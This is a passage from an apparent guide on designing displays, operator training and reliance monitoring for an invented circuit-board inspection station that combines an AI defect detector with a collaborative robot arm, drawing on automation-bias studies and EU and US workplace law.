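A score of 82 means little until someone has checked how many boards with similar scores were defective, and workers need that number more than the score. At the invented station, the less sensitive setting described earlier produces 35 flags a shift, of which 15 are right. The normal setting adds another 33, of which only four are right. The screen could label the first group "strong" and state that about four in ten are right, and label the rest "weak" and state that about one in eight is right.

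This shows workers where a careful look is most likely to be useful, but it also gives them an excuse to dismiss every weak flag. If they did, four more defective boards would ship each shift. The figures go out of date when the defect rate changes, so someone has to recalculate them from boards that an independent person has examined.

A short reason can help if the worker can check it. With "Capacitor C14 missing", the worker knows where to look and what to check, while "anomaly detected" adds nothing to the flag. But a wrong reason can mislead in the same way as a misplaced box, because a worker who finds C14 in place may approve a board with a crack elsewhere. More text isn't necessarily better, since the research mentioned earlier links elaborate explanations to over-reliance.

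Aharari (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, proposes showing more evidence as the model's confidence falls. Above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worker sees only whether the item passed. Between 0.60 and 0.90, the screen adds a subtle overlay, and at 0.60 or below, it automatically shows measurements and the suspect area. If a mistake would be serious, the screen shows the full evidence at any confidence up to 0.90. Aharari developed the idea from two food-inspection systems and offers the thresholds as starting points. Aharari has not yet tested whether the display reduces mistakes.

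The proposal saves workers from reading details they don't need, but it shows them the least information when the model is wrong but its confidence is high. If the model passed a cracked board with a confidence of 0.97, the screen would show only "OK", even on a high-risk line. High confidence is a poor reason to stop looking, although low confidence is a good reason to look harder.

*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) suggests another option when the model lacks confidence, which is to show similar past cases on the screen with the labels that both the model and human inspectors gave them. This could help a worker decide whether a mark is dust or a crack, but it is also untested. The examples should come only from independently examined boards.

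Sometimes the screen should show no recommendation. Software can measure blur and darkness directly and request a new picture. Detecting a type of board that was missing from the model's training data is much harder, and the model's confidence may stay high. When production of a new board begins, the team leader should therefore keep recommendations off until someone has tested the model on it.

### Showing where the arm will move

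The worker also has to anticipate how the arm will move. This is easiest when the arm follows a fixed path, which workers soon learn without any display. When a model plans a new path for each board, workers can't learn the path this way, so the station needs to show them where the arm will move next.

| Signal | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on the arm | Workers may notice it while looking at a board | Shows that the arm will move, but not where |
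| Path projected onto the bench | Shows the area to keep clear | Hands and parts can hide it, and it shows little about height |
| Sound | Works when nobody is looking | Noise or ear protection can mask it, and 1,000 beeps a shift are tiring |
| Message on the screen | Can explain why the arm is waiting | Useless to someone looking elsewhere |

The signal has to give the worker time to react before the arm starts its delivery. If a worker needs 0.5 seconds to notice the signal and another 0.3 seconds to pull a hand back half a metre, a warning 0.3 seconds before the movement comes too late. One second is a more reasonable minimum, since it covers the 0.8 seconds needed and leaves a small margin. Holding the arm still for that second before each of 1,000 deliveries would lose about 17 minutes a shift, but the line can avoid this delay if the signal starts while the arm is still picking up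 the board.

Once the signal starts, the model must not change the arm's path, because the projection could then show one route while the arm takes another. The arm must still be able to stop. If the model has to keep replanning, the projection should cover every area the arm might enter.

None of these signals can replace the limits on speed, force and distance. If workers reach in whenever a green lamp is on, the lamp becomes a safety function and needs a suitable performance level. An ordinary display should therefore never indicate that it is safe to reach in. Workers may still treat an unlit warning lamp as permission, so the arm has to be safe even when the signal fails.

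Workers also need a message when the arm is stopped. "Waiting for sensor: will restart by itself" would have been more useful than "Stopped" to the service worker who cleaned the reflector, although lockout would still have been necessary.

### Robots that encourage or apologise

Some researchers have tried to make robots easier to work with through speech and facial expressions. In a pilot study reported in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a talking robot. One version answered questions and otherwise did little but check in after long silences. The other also offered encouragement and help when its software inferred that someone was struggling. Participants reported more trust in the more responsive robot, but the two groups' accuracy on the puzzles did not reliably differ. The study was small, and because of dropouts and scheduling,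 the final groups were not fully random.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched building materials or gathered information about them. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust ratings dropped sharply after the failure and then partly recovered, by 44% in the delivery task and 38% in the information task. The recovery was mostly in ratings of interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly.

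These trust scores come from questionnaires, and neither robot was a factory arm. The results still suggest a risk in choosing a friendly display, which can raise trust without making the work more accurate. If the gripper drops a board, an apology won't keep it from dropping the next one. A message such as "Grip lost, air pressure low: call maintenance" gives the worker a reason to distrust the gripper until someone repairs it. An employer comparing two displays should count the wrong decisions workers make with each, and treat their ratings as a measure of comfort.

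### A display for the example station

This specification assumes that the worker can check most marks at a glance and that a missed defect is costly but not dangerous.

| Situation | What the screen shows | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | The plain image and "No defect marked" in grey, with no green tick | Searches the whole board |
| Strong flag | A thin outline, a short reason such as "C14 missing?" and "About 4 in 10 of these flags are right" | Checks the marked area and, if it is sound, searches the rest |
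| Weak flag | The same, with "About 1 in 8 of these flags is right" | The same |
| Flag with no reliable location | "Possible defect, location unknown" and no outline | Searches the whole board |
| Poor image | "No recommendation: image too dark" | Takes a new picture or inspects unaided |
| One board in ten, chosen at random | The plain image until the worker records a judgement, then any recommendation | Judges first, then confirms or changes the decision |

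The specification uses an outline because a heatmap can cover the defect. One key hides the outline, and the "accept" and "reject" buttons are the same size. When a worker rejects a flag, the screen removes the outline and shows the whole board again before the worker can approve the board. The specification includes this step because of the misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiments, and the step should take no longer than searching an unflagged board. On the boards that workers judge first, the software saves both the first and the final decision.

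Messages about the arm appear on a separate panel, so nobody confuses stopping the model with stopping the robot. The panel shows where the arm will go next, what it is waiting for and whether it can restart by itself. A lamp on the arm lights at least one second before each movement.

Before accepting the display, the employer should have operators try it at the bench, at normal speed and in their usual gloves and glasses. They should be able to read every message from where they stand and tell strong flags from weak ones without relying on colour. If they can't find the suspect area on the real board within a few seconds of seeing the outline, the image needs to face the same way as the board in the holder.

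## Training workers to judge recommendations

A display can show the worker at the hypothetical station that about four in ten strong flags are right, but the worker must still judge which ones. That takes practice on boards where the model is wrong. Production provides very little of this practice because the model misses one defect a shift, and a worker who overlooks that defect rarely finds out.

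### What each person must be able to do

A training aim should describe something an assessor can watch, such as an operator rejecting a flag caused by glare and then searching the rest of the board. An aim like "understands the limits of AI" is unsuitable because nobody can observe whether an operator has met it.

| Role | With the model's recommendations | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Name the conditions in which the model fails; search a board unaided; reject a flag; put a doubtful board on hold | Stop the arm; restart it after a routine stop; report a fault without trying to fix it |
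| Team leader | Notice an unusual run of flags; switch the recommendations off and run the line without them | Find the cause of a stop; restart after a fault once the area is clear |
| Maintenance technician | Check the camera and lighting with boards whose defects are known | Lock out the station; release stored energy; test the safety functions afterwards |
| Person responsible for the model | Give its error rates for flagged and unflagged boards separately; compare two versions on the same boards | Recognise a software change that needs the safety engineer's approval |
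| Cleaner or agency worker who does not inspect | Leave boards on hold where they are | Press the emergency stop; stay out of the arm's area; know whom to call |

Checking a recommendation independently means using evidence that did not come from the model. An operator can tilt the board under a lamp, look at the joint through a magnifier or compare the board with one known to be good. Rereading the model's score or running the model again on the same picture is not an independent check.

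The assessor should also ask each operator to switch off the model and then, separately, to stop the arm. Someone who confuses the two controls may turn off the recommendations while the arm keeps moving.

### Why robot safety needs its own course

A robot safety course covers the station's hazards, the stop and restart procedures, and lockout, but not how to judge recommendations, so an operator can pass it and still ship cracked boards. An operator who has taken only a course on recommendations may judge flags very well but still reach behind the holder to retrieve a dropped board.

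The two courses also teach conflicting habits. Near the arm, a worker should take every warning seriously and stop the robot when in doubt, since a needless stop delays work by only a few seconds. At the screen, most flags are false alarms that the worker has to dismiss. A trainee who learns both lessons in one afternoon could start dismissing the arm's warning lamp as a false alarm too. Separate sessions and tests make this less likely, and the trainer should point out the difference.

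Virtual reality suits part of the robot course because a trainee can clear a jam without locking out the arm, see the arm restart and learn from the mistake without getting hurt. But a headset does not reproduce the stiffness of a real isolating switch or the noise that makes a warning sound hard to hear, so the trainee should still demonstrate each procedure at the station.

### Being told about failures and experiencing them

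The easiest way to prepare workers for a model's mistakes is to warn them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether a warning is enough in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a simulated spacecraft cabin. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair.

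All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check the system themselves. During training, half of them worked with an aid that detected all ten faults. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter used feedback to make sure they knew.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly but missed two and misdiagnosed the last.

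| Share of students who made the error | Warned only | Warned and exposed to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had experienced misses also called up more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14. Each group had only about a dozen people, so one person changes these percentages by about ten points, but the gap at the first miss is far too large for one or two people to account for.

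By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned were doing almost as well as the others. Experiencing one real miss had apparently taught them what the warning had not. In the simulation, an overlooked fault soon becomes obvious because it sends the cabin's readings far out of range. At an inspection station, an overlooked board is boxed and shipped, so workers won't learn the same lesson on the job unless their employer arranges it.

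Seeing an aid fail once can make people less likely to follow its later mistakes. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a similar task. The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, but half had also seen it give one at the start. Two of those 44 students (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had seen only correct ones until then. The number of correct diagnoses in between, five or 20, made no significant difference.

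These students had spent about four hours learning to find faults without the aid, and those who failed a 45-minute test could not take part. They therefore knew how to check a diagnosis before they used an aid that could be wrong. The low error rates may not apply to a new operator who cannot yet recognise a bad solder joint.

### Practice with one kind of error does little for another

In the 2008 experiment, seeing the aid miss faults made students check more when it reported none. This experience did not make them better at rejecting the aid's wrong diagnosis, which about three-quarters of them followed. On the earlier faults, both groups had looked at only 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

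An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. Wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. Together, the results suggest that people learn which part of an aid to doubt. That is sensible if the other parts are reliable, but it leaves a gap in training if they are not. However, older work by Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a system to others.

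A further experiment compared these two kinds of training and tested whether the effect lasts. Forty-five people each trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. They returned a week later for a three-hour test in which the aid both missed and misdiagnosed faults. Those who had trained with misses were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. In general, people made many more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. The kinds of training had also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

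At the invented station, a missed fault would be a defective board with no flag, and a wrong diagnosis would be a defective board flagged in the wrong place. Operators need to practise with both, and with false alarms, which are by far the model's most common mistake. None of these three failure-training experiments included false alarms. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) studied them with professional airport security screeners, whose job is much closer to inspection.

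People can look at the right evidence and still make the wrong decision. In the 2008 experiment, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to reject it. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned students immediately after the final decision to find out why. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. Trainers should therefore ask operators to say what they see ("the joint is dull and there is a gap on the left"), not just watch whether they look.

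### How an exercise can teach the wrong lesson

Practicing with a model that makes no errors can make people trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

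| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment did not compare kinds of introduction, so it cannot show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed. But a supplier's demonstration, in which the model finds every defect, is the same kind of introduction. The results also show that years of experience help but are far from sufficient.

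Too many errors could have the opposite effect. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants judged ten reviews with advice from an AI system, did an exercise with eight more, then judged another ten. The advice was right for eight reviews in each set of ten, but for only four of the eight in the exercise.

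The exercise was meant to teach participants when to doubt the advice. For each of eight reviews, they marked whether the advice was correct, adjusted the words the system had highlighted as evidence, and then got feedback. A control group judged the same reviews without feedback.

| Measure, in the groups that did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews judged correctly | 67% | 63% |
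| Switched to right advice after a wrong first judgement | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first judgement when the advice was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Participants became less willing to accept right advice and no better at resisting wrong advice. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but the groups that did the exercise did not differ significantly from the control group, so tiredness or some other cause may explain part or all of the decline. The study is a reason to be careful with exercises in which half the advice is wrong, but it does not prove that they do harm.

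The exercise may also have addressed the wrong problem. Before it began, participants thought the advice had been right for about six reviews out of ten, when it had been right for eight. They would have scored 80% by accepting all of it. People who trust a model too little don't need a lesson in its weaknesses, so an employer should find out which mistakes trainees make before choosing an exercise.

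The order of correct and wrong advice in the exercise might also matter. When the exercise began with wrong advice, the share of participants who switched to correct advice fell from 43% to 29%. When it began with correct advice, 14 of 60 participants later matched or beat the system's accuracy without accepting all of its advice, compared with nine in each of the other two exercise groups and 11 in the control group. None of these differences between orders was significant, so they justify little more than not starting the exercise with a run of wrong advice.

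Other attempts to improve how people use advice have also had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments, in which measures such as explanations and interface changes helped in seven cases, made matters worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices. Employers therefore still need to test a training method on their own operators, even if it sounds convincing.

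### A programme for the example station

This programme takes a new operator about a day and a half before supervised production begins. That time excludes the robot safety course, which comes first because the practice takes place at the bench.

| Stage | What the operator does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of limits | Makes the model fail on purpose | The operator can name the main causes of failure |
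| Unaided practice | Inspects 100 boards, 20 of them defective, with no recommendations | The operator finds about as many defects as an experienced inspector does on the same boards |
| Mixed practice | Inspects 200 boards with right and wrong recommendations | The operator can give a reason for each decision that refers to the board |
| Supervised production | Works five shifts with an experienced operator and no output target | The supervisor and the operator agree on nearly all rechecked boards |
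| Refresher | Inspects 20 prepared boards a week, and repeats the mixed practice after a major change | Continues for as long as the operator does the job |

**Demonstrating the model's limits.** The person responsible for the model brings a list of its known weaknesses, and the trainee reproduces them. Tilting the lamp puts glare on a connector and produces a false alarm. A thumbprint on the lens may hide a crack. The trainee can also show the model a type of board missing from its training data and see that it may still return a confident answer. The demonstration usually takes less than an hour.

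Trainees learn to inspect before they see any recommendation, as the students in the 2010 experiment did. Another reason for this order is that, in an experiment that trained 102 people for a quality-control task, an AI system that made the decisions for them reduced their sense of autonomy, motivation and engagement. Someone must have examined all the practice boards independently of the model.

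**Mixed practice.** The 200 boards are divided as follows:

| Practice boards | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged, with the defect inside the mark | 12 |
| Flagged, with the defect somewhere else on the board | 2 |
| Flagged, but good | 36 |
| Not flagged, and good | 146 |
| Not flagged, but defective | 4 |

Of the 200 recommendations, 42 (21%) are wrong, counting the two flags that mark the wrong place. The share within each group matters more than the overall share. Among the 50 flags, 14 (28%) fall on defective boards, the same share as in production. If half the practice flags were right, trainees would learn to trust flags too much, even though the exercise contained many errors.

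The unflagged boards cannot match production as closely. At the production rate of one miss in every 1,000 boards, a trainee would need four shifts of practice to see four misses. The exercise therefore makes missed defects about 25 times as common among the unflagged boards as they are in production. The model misses four of the 18 defects in the exercise, a share close to the two in ten that worked in the 2008 experiment. Trainees need to know that this rate is artificially high, or they may expect a hidden defect in every batch and start scrapping good boards.

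The mix is a judgement based on experiments with students and simulated spacecraft. If trainees reject many correct flags or scrap many good boards after the exercise, the trainer should change the mix.

After the trainee judges each board, the trainer points out the defect on the real board or confirms that there is none. A screen that displays only "correct" or "incorrect" does not show the trainee why. Trainees can learn to see a crack, but the participants who judged hotel reviews did not improve even with feedback each time, perhaps because the signs of a false review are vague.

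The trainer should separately count the correct flags an operator rejects, the false alarms they accept, and the defects they overlook when the model has missed them. A single score for agreeing with the model would reward over-reliance. With only four defects missed by the model, the result is also weak evidence of an individual's ability, since an operator who normally catches two-thirds of such defects has about one chance in five of catching all four. The counts are useful for coaching but too small for deciding who keeps the job.

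During five shifts of supervised production, an experienced operator rechecks every flag the trainee rejects and a random sample of the boards that passed unflagged. The output target does not apply, because a trainee who has to hurry will practise taking shortcuts. The supervisor also sets up one routine stop and one doubtful board, and checks whether the trainee follows the restart and hold procedures without help.

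**Refresher.** The 20 prepared boards take about ten minutes a week. The operator repeats the mixed practice after a new version of the model, a new type of board or a long absence. The experiments above don't establish how often refreshers are necessary, but the differences in trust had faded a week after training, so relying on one course a year seems risky.

The final test should be part of the paid course. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a programme that combined robotics training with six modules for users of AI. Because of a scheduling mishap, only three of the 13 people in the first round took the final test. The organisers also measured what people learned in each module with a single question in that round, and with five in the second. An employer with records like those from the first round would know almost nothing about what the attendees could do.

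### Keeping the ability to judge unaided

A trained operator may still lose the skill of spotting defects, because the model finds nearly all of them first. If the model fails, the operator has to take over a task that nobody there has done regularly for months.

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in automated process plants. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they face unusual conditions. She argued that these operators need to be more skilled than average and have less to do, but automation tends to produce the opposite. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people in the laboratory had trouble returning to manual work after using an aid that had done most of the job for them.

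Installing a robot can quickly reduce how much practice workers get at inspection. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot arm with a camera that inspects kitchen-appliance panels at the manufacturer Silverline. The number of operators at the final inspection station fell from three to one, and eye tracking recorded 82% fewer looks at the part during inspection. In interviews, operators welcomed the lower noise and physical effort, but several felt less involved in the work and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

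The project counts the drop in looks as a success because it means less visual work, but it also gives operators far less practice at seeing defects. Nobody tested whether the operators became worse at inspecting by themselves, so the result is evidence of a cause of skill loss, not of the loss itself. The smaller team is another risk, because the factory has to find someone else who can still do the job if the one remaining operator is ill.

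Some skills are not worth preserving. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, where losing speed matters little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Inspection at the invented station is also a narrow skill, but the model is wrong about 50 boards a shift. The employer can let workers lose the skill only if it is prepared to stop the line whenever the model is out of use.

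Workers already get some practice from the boards they judge before seeing a recommendation. If they judge one board in ten this way, those boards contain about two defects a shift. The weekly set of 20 prepared boards can include five more, of types the worker has not seen for a while. Rotating operators through an unaided station also helps, if the factory still has one. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which people took back a monitoring task for ten minutes, gives some support for such periods of unaided work. However, it tested attention over a short period and cannot show that ten minutes a week will preserve a skill for years.

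Employers can test their plan for a model failure by running the whole line without the model for an hour every few months. If the operators can't keep up or miss many known defects, the plan won't work in practice.

### What the law requires

European law requires safety training whatever technology a station uses. Under the Framework Directive of 1989, employers must give each worker health and safety training specific to the job when the worker is hired or transferred, and when they introduce new equipment or technology. They must adapt the training to new risks and repeat it if necessary. Workers do not pay for it, and it normally takes place during working hours. The directive on work equipment also requires specific training for people who repair or maintain machines.

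In the United States, the general duty clause applies to hazards at robot stations, and OSHA's lockout rule contains the most detailed training duty. Employers must train the workers who lock out machines and explain the purpose of the procedure to the workers who operate them. They must retrain workers when a change in jobs or machines creates a new hazard, or when an inspection shows that workers are not following the procedure. Employers must also certify the training with each worker's name and the dates.

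These rules protect people from injury. They would cover operator training for a model that judges whether a gripper is safe, but they do not require anyone to teach operators how to judge a scratch on a circuit board.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act goes further because it applies beyond safety and high-risk systems. In the version adopted in 2024, it requires organisations that develop or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". The measures must take account of people's knowledge and experience and of how the organisation uses the system. The duty also covers others who operate the system on the organisation's behalf, which would include agency workers. It began to apply in February 2025.

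In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the employer's training duty in Article 4 of the AI Act with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage such training. The Act was amended in July 2026, so an employer should take its present duty from the consolidated text of Article 4 and disregard course material written before the amendments. The Article 26 training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems does not depend on Article 4.

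A general online course on artificial intelligence would be weak preparation for the hypothetical station, because it might explain neural networks very well without mentioning the glare on the connector. A better training record would list the model's weaknesses, the trainee's results on the practice boards and the model version the trainee used.

### Where training cannot make up for poor design

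*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. The failure-exposure experiments are broadly consistent with this, because although exposure reduced errors substantially, 18% of the students who had experienced misses still overlooked the next one. An employer that needs fewer errors than that has to change the station as well as train its workers.

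Improving the display is often a better first step than training workers. In the Siemens experiment by Senoner and colleagues, every worker had passed a tutorial, but those who saw only a score still judged the boards less accurately than those who also saw a heatmap.

A model can also be too unreliable to be worth training people to use. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may leave people worse off than no aid. That threshold is difficult to apply to defect flags. The invented station's model is well above it when judged on all boards, but its flags are right far less often than that, even though they catch nearly all the defects. To settle whether the model helps, the employer can have trained operators inspect the same set of boards with and without it. If they do no better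 with the model, the employer needs to improve it before giving operators more training.

Training cannot make up for a lack of time. An operator who knows how to search a board in 20 seconds cannot do so if the conveyor allows only five. It also cannot make a person react fast enough to replace the automatic stop on the robot arm. The Framework Directive's general principles of prevention reflect these limits by putting the avoidance of risks first and instructions to workers last. When several trained operators make the same mistake on the same kind of board, another course is unlikely to help, and the employer should look at the lighting, the screen or the pace of the line.

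## Checking reliance and safety after the start of production

A station that passed every test before production can still get worse. Operators may check less as they get used to the model, a supplier may change the boards, or someone may fit a heavier gripper. The employer needs figures that reveal such changes. The share of recommendations that operators accept reveals very little about them, though it is the easiest figure to collect.

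### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 38 of 950 | 20 of 950 |
| All recommendations accepted | 932 | 932 |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 4% |
| Under-reliance rate | 4% | 2.1% |
| Right decisions | 942 | 978 |

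Operators A and B each accept 932 recommendations, but A makes 58 mistakes and B makes 22. The model alone would make 50, so the line would make fewer mistakes without operator A's judgement. To find this out, the employer needs someone to examine boards independently of both the operator and the model and establish which recommendations were wrong.

Even the two reliance rates don't measure who ships more defective boards. At the invented station, 49 of the 50 wrong recommendations are false alarms and one is a missed defect. Suppose operator B accepts one false alarm and passes the missed defect, and 19 of the 20 right recommendations that B rejects are correct flags. B then ships all 20 defective boards. If operator A's mistakes are accepting 20 false alarms and scrapping 38 good unflagged boards, A ships no defective boards. The employer should therefore count mistakes on flagged and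 unflagged boards separately.

### Published measures of reliance

An operator who accepts a right recommendation may have reached the same conclusion without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to judge each case before and after seeing the advice, and calculate two rates from the cases where the first judgement and the advice differ:

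- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switch to right advice after a wrong first judgement.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people keep a right first judgement despite wrong advice.

The invented station can supply these data, because operators judge one board in ten before they see the model's output. Over 20 shifts, that makes 2,000 boards and about 100 wrong recommendations. The results might look like this:

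| First judgement and recommendation | Boards | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator wrong, model right | 50 | Operator switches on 30 |
| Operator right, model wrong | 90 | Operator keeps the first judgement on 81 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Wrong on all 10 |
| Both right | 1,850 | Right on all 1,850 |

Relative AI reliance is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 81 out of 90, or 90%. The operator accepted 19 of the 100 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 19%. The formula in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* instead divides the nine boards on which the operator switched from right to wrong by all 140 initial disagreements, which gives 6%. Anyone comparing two suppliers' over-reliance rates should check that both used the same formula.

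Schemmer and colleagues leave out the ten boards on which both the person and the advice were wrong, because when the two agree, it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the advice. That makes sense in a study of how advice changes people's minds, but at an inspection station those ten boards may include defects that nobody found. The employer therefore also needs the ordinary over-reliance rate.

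An operator can partly accept a recommendation that is a number, such as a process setting. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure of this, weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the recommended value. For example, an operator might plan to set a soldering temperature of 240°C when the model recommends 250°C. If the operator then chooses 245°C, the weight is one half.

An overall reliance score can also hide whether people are catching an AI system's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. An employer who looked only at the overall score might conclude that explanations had made people better at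 catching the system's mistakes.

### Why trust questionnaires are no substitute

A trust questionnaire takes ten minutes and is a quicker alternative to examining boards independently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores followed AI advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Agreement is itself a poor measure, as operators A and B show.

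A low trust score can be a good sign. In the same study, people who used the underlying evidence tended to report less trust, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An operator who gives that answer is doing the job properly, and a campaign to raise trust could make the inspection worse.

Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why a figure has changed. If operators suddenly reject more correct flags, their answers may reveal a rumour about the new software or a screen that is hard to read.

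### Inserting known errors

Production supplies plenty of evidence about flagged boards, because a second person can re-examine the boards operators scrapped and the flags they rejected.

Unflagged defects are much harder to study. If operators miss a third of the defects that the model misses, about one in 2,700 of the unflagged boards they pass is defective. Someone who re-examined 50 of these boards every shift would find a defect about once every 55 shifts. The practical alternative is to seed errors by putting boards with known defects on the line and counting how many the operators catch.

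A seeded board must never reach a customer, whatever the operator decides:

1. The trainer chooses boards with real defects, photographs the defects and records the serial numbers.
2. Before the boards enter the line, the shipping software blocks those numbers permanently.
3. The inspection software hides any flag for those numbers and leaves all other boards alone.
4. A scanner after the operator's bench diverts every seeded board into a locked box.
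5. At the end of the shift, a second person counts the boards. If one is missing, nothing from that shift leaves the building until someone finds it.

Hiding the model's flag on an ordinary production board would be simpler than seeding defects, but then only the operator could catch a real defect. The seeded defects should resemble those the model misses, because large scratches are easy to spot and would overstate how well operators detect defects.

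Nobody should deliberately introduce errors into anything that protects people, such as the arm's speed, a safety sensor or the verdict on a gripper in use. If technicians rely on a model to judge grippers, the trainer can test the technicians with a worn gripper on a workbench, away from the robot.

### How many seeded errors are enough

An operator who misses a share *p* of seeded defects has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of catching all *n* of them. For someone who misses one in ten, the chance of catching 30 out of 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A perfect score on 30 boards therefore makes a miss rate well above 10% unlikely, but says little about lower rates. The rule of thumb used earlier for the learned detector gives these upper limits:

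| Seeded defects, none missed | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

At one seeded defect per shift and five shifts a week, an operator takes six weeks to reach 30 and more than a year to reach 300. Seeding ten a shift would be faster, but the operator would meet 11 unflagged defects a shift instead of one and would probably search harder than usual, making the measured miss rate too low. Ten operators with one seeded defect per shift each can together reach 300 in six weeks, but the result then describes the station, not any individual operator.

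Small samples are also too imprecise for ranking operators. An operator who misses six out of 30 has a measured rate of 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. If one operator misses four and a colleague misses eight, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Operators should know that the employer seeds errors, roughly how often, how the boards are kept out of shipments and who sees the results, but not which boards to expect. If the employer kept the whole scheme secret, operators would probably discover it the first time someone recognised a board, and they might then suspect a trap in every odd-looking part. After each shift, the trainer should show operators the defects they missed, which also exposes them to some of the kinds of defects they no longer find themselves because the model finds them first.

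### Changes that require a new safety assessment

Counting decisions does not show whether the arm is still safe. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes ISO 10218 as stating that risks vary with how a robot is integrated, installed, programmed, operated and maintained. A change to any of these can undermine an assessment that was correct when the team wrote it.

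| Change | What it may affect | What to repeat before production resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Sharp edges, clamping points, dropped parts | Hazard list; force and pressure measurements |
| Load | Contact force, braking, grip | The same measurements with the heaviest part; stopping distance |
| Layout | Places where the arm could trap someone; areas hidden from a sensor | Hazard list; sensor coverage; separation distance |
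| Speed | Contact force, stopping time and distance | Contact and stopping measurements |
| Model | Depends on what the model controls | For flags, the check of operators' decisions; for paths, the tests of the fixed limits; for detecting people, the detection tests and the separation distance |

Small changes are the most likely to escape notice. Moving a trolley by 30 cm may not seem like a modification, but it may create a gap where the arm can trap a hand. A simple rule is to ask whether the change affects any number, photograph or drawing in the assessment. If it does, or if nobody knows, the arm stays stopped until the safety engineer decides what to do.

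The risk can also change when different people come near the robot. Hamrikova and colleagues describe a chess tournament in Moscow at which a robot arm broke a seven-year-old's finger. The arm had power and force limiting, but it had a rigid tool and no sensor to detect people, and nobody had adequately assessed the risk of a child moving unpredictably. A factory that opens its line to apprentices or visitors faces a similar but milder risk.

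Information from outside the workplace can also require a new assessment. The same paper mentions a 2020 notice about three models of robot arm that could move unexpectedly after a fault in an encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's position. The employer should name someone to receive such notices, and should reassess the station after any injury or unplanned contact.

### How drift shows in the records

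A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. This is called drift, and it happens when conditions at the station no longer match those in the training images. For example, a lamp may fade, the evening sun may reach the bench, or a new supplier may use a shinier coating.

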